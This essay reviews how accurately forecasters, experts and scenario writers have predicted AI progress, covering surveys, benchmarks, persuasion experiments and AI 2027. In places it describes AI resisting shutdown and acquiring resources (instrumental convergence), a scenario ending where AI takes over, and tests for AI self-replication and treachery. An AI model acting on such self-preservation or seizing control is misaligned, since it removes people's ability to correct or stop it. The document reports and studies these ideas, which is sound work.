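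Knowing the shape of the curve can also lead people to expect too much. Some respondents in AI Digest's survey argued that SWE-bench Verified was on the steep part of its S-curve and would soon be close to its maximum. They expected a score near 90%, but the score at the end of 2025 was 81%. Compared with o3's score of 72%, the odds of success had less than doubled in a year.

Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes. This suggests that he misread the curve partly because of a gap in his knowledge, which learning could fix. He may equally have known about S-curves for years and not thought of them when making his forecasts. Either way, he needed a small, specific correction rather than another argument for why AI might transform the world.

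### Whether knowledge of AI helped

Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. He reckons that a good forecast would have been that whatever those leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

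This ranking fits the missing-knowledge explanation, since the people closest to the technology made the best forecasts. However, the company leaders also had unpublished information. They saw their own companies' models before release and knew how much computing power they had ordered. Their forecasts may have been better because of this information, rather than because they understood concepts that doubters lack. They also needed to raise money, so they would probably have made optimistic forecasts even if progress had been slow.

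AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades "the loudest public predictions about AI", shows a much worse record for prominent optimists. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked only one correct, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for being loud are hardly a fair sample. The site also counts a prediction as wrong if it comes true late, while Todd's rule of thumb allows a delay of up to a year. The stricter rule would suit a company deciding when to buy computers, but Todd's is adequate for judging whether AI is advancing quickly.

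Within LEAP, experts' forecasts differed little by profession. The Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the roughly 20 expected by chance. If forecasters mainly needed detailed knowledge of machine learning, computer scientists' forecasts should have differed noticeably from economists'. Perhaps experts in every profession had already learned the same few relevant ideas. Members of the public, however, expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases, and on the evidence so far the experts' higher forecasts were closer to what happened.

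So knowing something about AI helps, but the benefit seems to level off, and even knowledgeable people made forecasts that were too low. LEAP's experts were off by five years on LiveCodeBench Pro, and AI Digest's respondents expected half the actual revenue. These errors look systematic, which could be explained by faulty reasoning or by facts that hadn't been discovered yet. In 2024, nobody knew for certain that the new way of training models to reason would keep working so well.

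In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He still thinks this was probably true at the time. But he also suspected that language models were poorly suited to forecasting, because they didn't seem good at producing insights close to the limits of human knowledge. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus forecasting competition. He had described the models of 2025 correctly but treated one of their weaknesses as a limit of the technology itself. More experience with those models might have strengthened his suspicion.

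### GDP and employment

Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy, where AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

Transformative AI is defined by changes to the world, not by test scores, so AI's practical effects matter more here than any benchmark. A doubter can fairly say that AI has passed many exams without bringing anything like an industrial revolution. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as the optimists expect but useful only as fast as the sceptics expect. Epoch largely agrees, but notes that revenue has grown faster than either side predicted. Even in *AI 2027*, a scenario with very rapid progress,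 the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

AI companies' revenue can grow quickly while the wider economy looks normal. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, less than a thousandth of world output, which is well over $100 trillion a year. If that revenue kept growing 4.8-fold a year, as it did in 2025, it would reach about $11 trillion after three more years, roughly a tenth of today's world output. That growth may not continue, just as world oil consumption didn't keep doubling. Doubters and believers such as Todd both predicted no effect on GDP so far, so the lack of one doesn't favour either side.

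### One fast period counted many times

A long list of forecasts that were too low is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions overlap. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks rise and fall together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. If that ability improves quickly, a forecaster's single expectation of fast or slow progress will prove right or wrong on all five benchmarks.

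How strongly the tournament's four AI results favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the chance of all four, by the superforecasters' probabilities, would be the product of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%, or about one in 32,000. By the experts' probabilities it would be about one in 500, so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Suppose instead that a single advance in language models was bound to produce either all four results or at most the easiest one. The chance of all four would then be the chance of the least likely one, Olympiad gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. That would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is presumably between these two, and closer to the lower one than you would guess from a table that lists the four results separately.

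Todd's review covers 18 months that began after progress had sped up, so it can't show that experts are always too cautious. Different people might have forecast better in a slower period. Simon's and Minsky's predictions were decades too early. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written in the year after ChatGPT appeared, compared those forecasts with what had happened and judged the researchers' overall view of progress "just right".

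Good short-run forecasters also disagree about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not noticeably more or less worried than the others. Thirty-eight questions, only some of them about AI, may be too few to reveal a connection. Predicting next year's benchmark scores may also require different skills from judging how AI will have affected the world by 2100.

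The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a no will favour the superforecasters' by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought a no was much more likely.

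## Whether people who know the arguments expect something different

AI experts forecast AI progress somewhat better than outsiders do, but that doesn't show which of their ideas helped them. If doubters are missing background knowledge, learning it should change what they expect. Researchers have looked for this effect by asking AI experts which ideas they know, by giving people arguments to read, and by having believers and sceptics debate for weeks. In most of these studies, the researchers asked how dangerous AI is, which is a different question from whether it will be transformative, because a person can be sure that AI will change everything and expect the change to go well.

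### Familiarity with instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An AI that manages a warehouse and an AI that searches for new drugs have different goals, but neither can succeed once it is switched off, and both could do better with more computers and money. If they plan well enough, both have a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, even without a survival instinct. Much of the case for worrying about advanced AI depends on this idea, which is counter-intuitive because ordinary machines don't resist being switched off.

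Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew this and other concepts. He had emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Of those who did, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (The paper's abstract misdescribes the 21% as everyone who had heard of it.)

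The experts were also unfamiliar with some concepts from their own field. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning textbooks. 51% agreed that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some apparently held a similar view without knowing the term.

People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With roughly a hundred respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about −0.4.

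Field thinks scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. But his sample included AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, and their answers differed greatly from everyone else's. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

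| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

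A handful of safety researchers could have produced the whole correlation. Field says they were 9.3% of respondents, and his percentages for the different professions fit 86 people rather than 111, which would make eight safety researchers. If familiarity made no difference to belief within either group, the correlation across the whole sample would be

*r* = *p*(1 − *p*) × Δ*x* × Δ*y* / (σ*x* × σ*y*)

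where *p* is the share of safety researchers, Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the gaps between the two groups' average familiarity and belief, and σ*x* and σ*y* are the standard deviations. On the statement about overstated risks, the gap is about −1.76 points and the standard deviation 1.19. Suppose that safety researchers rated their familiarity at 3.5 out of 4 on average and everyone else at 1, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The correlation then comes out at −0.22, almost exactly what Field found, though learning about instrumental convergence would have changed nobody's mind.

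Even without the safety researchers, concern could just as easily lead to familiarity as result from it. Someone who worries about AI is more likely to read about AI safety, and someone who thinks the subject is silly will probably avoid it. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did, so a sceptic could say that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work.

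The survey measured how concerned people were, not whether they were right. People who know the technical terms of astrology are probably also more likely to believe in it. AI experts did better than superforecasters in Todd's ranking, but it covers forecasts of what AI would be able to do, not of how much harm it would cause.

Statements such as "too far away to be worth worrying about" also combine a forecast with a value judgement. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opposing arguments about AI into their premises, separates the two. In one of its examples, two people disagree about whether automation will spread wealth or concentrate it, and about whether the change would be desirable. Two researchers who both expect AGI in thirty years could answer Field's question differently because one cares more about what happens then.

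### Giving researchers the arguments

Field also ran a randomised test, which avoids reverse causation. Each participant rated nine statements about AI, spent up to five minutes reading one of four texts, and rated the statements again. One text, by Stuart Russell, author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI will not do what people want. Another was Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies in general, and a third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The control text was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction.

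Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the control. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If their answers afterwards were as spread out as before, two groups of that size would have to differ by about a full point on the five-point scale for the test to have a good chance of detecting it. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive, but it could still easily have missed a modest effect.

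Some readers gave reasons for rejecting what they read. One complained about naive extrapolation from a graph, and said that the same logic applied to Moore's law would eventually produce transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. This is a reasonable objection to extending a curve forever, but a much weaker one to extending it for five years.

Five minutes may also be far too short for an argument with several unfamiliar steps, as the idea of inferential distance would predict. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented arguments for why advanced AI might be dangerous, and discussed their objections. Almost all the researchers had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue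 the goals its designers intend.

The researchers split roughly evenly on whether the arguments were valid. Some doubters thought that ordinary testing would catch the problems before anyone released a dangerous system, or that nobody would design an AI with a goal that gave it reason to resist being switched off. Those who had already heard of AI safety were a little more sympathetic to the arguments.

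Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also estimated when it might, at least some of them after saying it never would.

An hour's conversation seems to have had more effect than five minutes of reading, but Gates had no control group, and it's unclear from the phrase "a lasting effect" whether people became more worried or less. Gates could also find out what a researcher had misunderstood and address it, while Field's texts were the same for everyone. If doubters each lack a different piece of background knowledge, a conversation should work better than an article.

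### Weeks of debate between forecasters

At the end of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much.

Critics thought the tournament was not a fair test of whether arguments could change people's minds. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments, and that even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought AI was hype, and that he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

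The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a second project in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in fields the tournament covered. In the tournament, all 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

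The organisers asked the sceptics to first read Karnofsky's *The Most Important Century*, the series that includes the Duplicator and the argument about the galaxy. Over eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

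They were forecasting an existential catastrophe. The organisers defined this as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
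| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' forecasts barely changed. Four lowered theirs and five raised them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like background knowledge, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

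Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for each side's three best arguments, the two groups gave similar lists. Sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure to be careless. The concerned group correctly reported that sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and thought it would be very hard to kill everybody. One concerned participant, given the alias Yael, summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and her own side's as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that each side thought the outcome the other expected needed too many things to happen together.

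This comes close to the test believers should set for sceptics, which is to explain the argument without having to agree with it. The project was slightly less strict because the researchers, rather than the opposing side, judged the summaries. Three of the 11 concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people in both groups still felt misunderstood.

### What the two sides disagreed about

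The sceptics could imagine very powerful AI. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, compared with 88% for the concerned group. Such AI would probably be transformative on Karnofsky's definition if it were cheap enough, so the two groups agreed about most of what doubters are said to be unable to imagine.

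They disagreed about what would happen next. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. A sceptic the report calls Gus wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

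Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to four expectations:

- how long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

These differences reflected a disagreement about which past events to learn from. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are base rates, and no further fact about AI determines which one to use. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several steps.

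The two groups had tried to find events before 2030 that would bring them closer together. One of the best of about 250 suggested questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics said they would take such a demonstration much more seriously than a theoretical argument that it could happen.

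This effect is small partly because of arithmetic. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she may hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of holding that estimate already adds 0.1% to the average. So someone with a very low estimate has to expect that most evidence will hardly change it, even if she is open-minded.

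The project is good evidence that these sceptics knew the standard arguments. In Keynes's notation, the two groups had made their *h* much more alike and still reached very different values of α. If Keynes was right that each body of evidence justifies only one degree of belief, then at least one group was reasoning badly, or both had relevant experience that they couldn't put into words. The results don't show which group, if either, reasoned badly.

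These results also don't show that arguments never work. The organisers picked people who still gave less than 1% after the tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments had already convinced. A drug trial that enrolled only patients who hadn't responded to the drug would also find little effect. Someone who believes the arguments can also say that 80 hours wasn't enough. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to acquire. But unless someone specifies how long, people could use this reply to explain away any result.

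### Every task and every job

Researchers with the same knowledge can also give very different forecasts when the question changes. AI Impacts has asked some AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when all occupations will be fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

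In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, who gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and of every job being automatable by 2116, a gap of 69 years. This seems to be the latest large survey to include both dates.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | in 45 years | in 122 years |
| 2022 | by 2060 | by 2164 |
| 2023 | by 2047 | by 2116 |

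*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first of these surveys, describes the two questions as logically similar. It also found that researchers from Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those from North America expected this in 74. Both groups had published at the same conferences, so it is hard to see what technical fact only one group could have known.

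The medians understate the inconsistency. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* gives the dates at which the combined forecasts from 2023 reach other probabilities. The chance for jobs reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% in 2843, while the chance for tasks reaches 50% in 2047. So the researchers as a group gave the jobs outcome less than a 20% chance of happening by 2047, though it should be at least as likely as the tasks outcome, to which they gave 50%.

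A real difference between the questions might explain part of the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that automating all labour requires companies to adopt the technology once it exists, which could take decades. But AI Impacts asked when jobs could be automated, not when they would be. Researchers answering the survey in a hurry could have overlooked this, as people reviewing it did, and given sensible answers to a different question.

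Others may have thought that a job is more than its tasks. A head teacher has to decide which of a hundred problems to deal with first and take the blame if the choice is wrong. Deciding is arguably a task too, but a researcher who hears "task" may think of marking an essay. People may also doubt that a machine could ever be a better priest, however good its sermons. These are reasons to expect some gap, but a researcher who had them in mind should also have given a later date for "every task", since hearing confession is something human workers do.

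The 2047 and 2116 answers most likely differ because many respondents had no settled forecast and produced one from whatever the question brought to mind. That would be the same kind of mistake people make with fault trees, where the wording of the diagram changes the estimate. Missing background knowledge can't explain the difference, because both groups came from the same population of experts. The difference doesn't show whether 2047 was too early or 2116 too late.

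AI Impacts combines the two sets of answers into a single median of 2073. This is a fair summary of what the researchers said, but combining inconsistent answers doesn't make them better reasoned. The earlier date has also received far more publicity, so most people who have heard what AI experts expect have heard only that date.

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel a more careful question, which mentions both tasks and occupations. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. This definition excludes the hardest tenth of tasks and physical jobs such as plumbing, so the panel's median date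 of 2050 isn't directly comparable with either 2047 or 2116.

### Presenting the arguments to the public

Few studies have tested how arguments about AI affect ordinary people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

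Before and after, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate among the 89 people who completed both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
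|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These results only partly fit the missing-knowledge explanation. It predicts that the arguments will have the most effect on people who haven't heard them, and they did. But it also predicts that newcomers will start with lower estimates than informed people and then catch up. At Harvard, people who knew a lot and people who knew a little started with similar estimates, and after the talk those who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more.

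Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They may have learned something important, or they may have just heard a persuasive speaker without yet knowing the best objections, while the self-described experts had heard both sides before. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, so the drop in the experts' estimates could easily be chance.

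The study had no control group, and Soares both co-wrote it and gave the talk. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median answer before it began was already about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in the 2023 survey. An audience that already agrees is a poor test of whether an argument can persuade doubters, and some people may have given a higher number after the talk to be polite.

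### Concern among people who build AI

The sceptical forecasters of 2023 said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and the views of LEAP's superforecasters have shifted as AI has advanced. Concern also appears widespread among people who work on AI. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

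Neither is directly comparable with Field's survey, and people who sign a statement are not a random sample of their colleagues. Still, it is hard to attribute so much concern to people learning the theory, because it had been available for years. New systems gave them evidence that nobody had in 2022.

Long experience of AI doesn't prevent surprise either. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and has worked in AI for a decade, writes that every few months she is "surprised again and again at how rapidly the technology advances", however often she updates her predictions. She can hardly lack background knowledge. If progress is always faster than she predicted, her updates have been too small, and she could correct for that by making the next one larger than the latest evidence seems to justify.

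## Detailed AI scenarios and the critics who know them

Some forecasters prepare for surprises by writing out, year by year, how AI might develop. They have to imagine far more than the students in Carroll's study, who pictured Jimmy Carter winning an election. They have to decide what happens next, why, and by what date, so readers can check the story later. If imagining the future in detail helps people forecast it, scenario writers should have a good record.

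### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like* (2021) more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on to 2026. He wanted to avoid starting with an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most storytellers do. Whenever he had to invent something, he asked what would really happen in that situation. He said this made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future", and he expected events to diverge from his story quickly.

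They stayed closer to it than he expected. He went through the story with the journalist Clara Collier, who published the conversation as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

| Prediction | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | 2023 | Training costs passed $100 million |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | The US restricted chip exports in late 2022 |
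| New factories start to relieve the chip shortage | 2024 | Most new factories ran late and the shortage got worse |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | An AI called Cicero played well in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
| Developers care more about letting models work for longer than about making them bigger | 2025 | Largely true |
| AI assistants do useful economic work | 2026 | True |
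| Propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate territories | 2026 | Did not happen |
| AI has not sped up world GDP growth | 2026 | True so far |

Kokotajlo also predicted that safety researchers would set traps to see whether AI systems behaved treacherously, get confusing results, and argue about them. Collier says this happened a lot in 2025.

Kokotajlo's best predictions were about language models, and he says he got them by asking what the obvious next step was. Once a model predicts text well, developers can train it to write text, which makes it a chatbot. They can then let it write notes to itself while it works towards an answer, a technique now called chain of thought. After that, several copies can divide a task and check each other's work. He called such groups "bureaucracies", and developers now build them as agent frameworks. He thinks he was lucky to get the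 years nearly right.

He sometimes predicted a result correctly but was wrong about how it would come about. He expected developers to produce AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research problems instead. He also expected AI assistants to play video games with their users. It hadn't occurred to him that processing the images would cost a lot and earn little, and he told Collier he should have done more rough calculations about the business side.

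He is less sure why he was wrong about propaganda. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be moderating political discussion in ways that favoured the left, and he assumed the trend would continue. Some of them later stopped, and others began to support Donald Trump. He also thinks bots could be influencing public opinion more than it appears, because the people who run them don't publish their results.

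### *AI 2027* and its pace

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented company whose AI systems keep improving at AI research. During 2027, the systems go from automating all programming to superintelligence. In one of the story's two endings, the companies keep racing and AI takes over. In the more hopeful one, the companies slow down.

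The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. After reaching the end, they threw the draft away and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 exercises in which people played companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people.

The team thought 2027 was the single most likely year (their mode). It was not their median, the year by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she sees only a 28% chance of superintelligence by the end of that year, and her median is 2029. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material as a story, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as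 roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The team therefore expected events to move more slowly than in the story.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the story with what had happened. For each prediction with a number, they estimated a pace multiplier, which is in effect

(time to reach a level in the story) / (time to reach it in reality)

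with both times counted from April 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out. The leading company in the story reached $500 billion in June 2025, after about two and a half months, while OpenAI reached it in October, after six. That makes a multiplier of about 0.4. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the team had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They did better on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

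Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged each category first to keep computing power from dominating, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

Dividing the story's timeline by the multiplier also gives a new forecast. In the story, the rise to superintelligence begins about 21 months after April 2025 and ends after about 33. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months (21/0.65) and end after about 51, which is late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 the team's preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to about 75%.

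A multiplier is useful only if events roughly follow the story's path. For the speed-up that AI gives to AI companies' software research, the team's multiplier was only 17%. Kokotajlo explained in a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts that they had overestimated how large the speed-up already was in April 2025, and that it had since grown about as fast as they expected from a lower starting point. Another reader there objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, one in which life goes on fairly normally until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Correctly predicting the normal period is only weak evidence that the later predictions are right.

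In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. The team had correctly predicted that AI would automate much of programming in early 2026. They had also expected that China would then merge its AI projects into one national effort, which did not happen, and a survey showed that public concern about AI had risen far less than they predicted.

Stronger evidence about the second part of the story came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

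Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

The AI Futures Project team had described an acceleration like this in detail in 2025 but was still surprised when it seemed to arrive. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the forecast earlier, with Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028. Even in August, the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance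 that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November.

### Whether writing the scenarios helped

Kokotajlo used the same method for every subject in his 2021 story, but he was much better at predicting language models than propaganda, chip factories or the games business. He knew more about language models, so his knowledge probably mattered more than the method. Politics may also be harder to predict.

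The method did make him ask questions he would otherwise have missed. As he wrote about chatbots with millions of users, he realised that people would ask them whether they had feelings, and that companies would have to decide how the chatbots should answer. He predicted that companies would first train chatbots to deny having feelings, and that customers would push for more interesting answers. He considers this prediction partly right, and told Collier that he only thought of the question because he had reached that point in the story. The fault tree experiments suggest why the method is useful, since people tend to overlook causes they haven't been shown.

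*AI 2027* can be compared with AI Digest's survey, whose respondents mostly knew about AI but had not written a scenario. Both groups overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, but Kokotajlo's team came much closer on revenue. Perhaps writing a scenario helped, because it made them imagine who would buy AI and what for. However, they published more than two months after the survey closed, and Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A fairer test would pick forecasters at random, have half of them write a scenario first, and score everyone's predictions.

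Selection could explain some of the success of the 2021 story. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop where other people presumably wrote stories too, and his is famous partly because it came true. Alexander introduced it to his readers with "He got it all right", before listing some exceptions. This objection is much weaker for *AI 2027*, which was famous before anyone could know how its predictions would turn out. Readers paid attention to it because of Kokotajlo's record, and it was again fairly accurate, at least for its first year and a half, which would not usually happen by luck alone.

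Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting artificial general intelligence by 2027 also became famous early. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates eight of his main predictions: three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The clearly wrong prediction was that openly released models would become less important.

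### Knowing a scenario without working it out

People can also read a scenario and take it seriously without understanding what it would mean. One person described reading *What failure looks like* several times before ChatGPT appeared and thinking it reasonably likely. In it, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines people gradually losing control to many AI systems that are already part of the economy. Yet the reader kept thinking about "AI boxing", which means keeping the first dangerous AI on an isolated computer while people decide whether to trust it.

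But in Christiano's world there is probably no clear moment when somebody builds the first general AI, and by the time AI is dangerous it is already in use throughout the economy, so boxing it would come too late. The reader later thought this would have been obvious to anyone who asked how the world of 2021 could turn into the one Christiano described.

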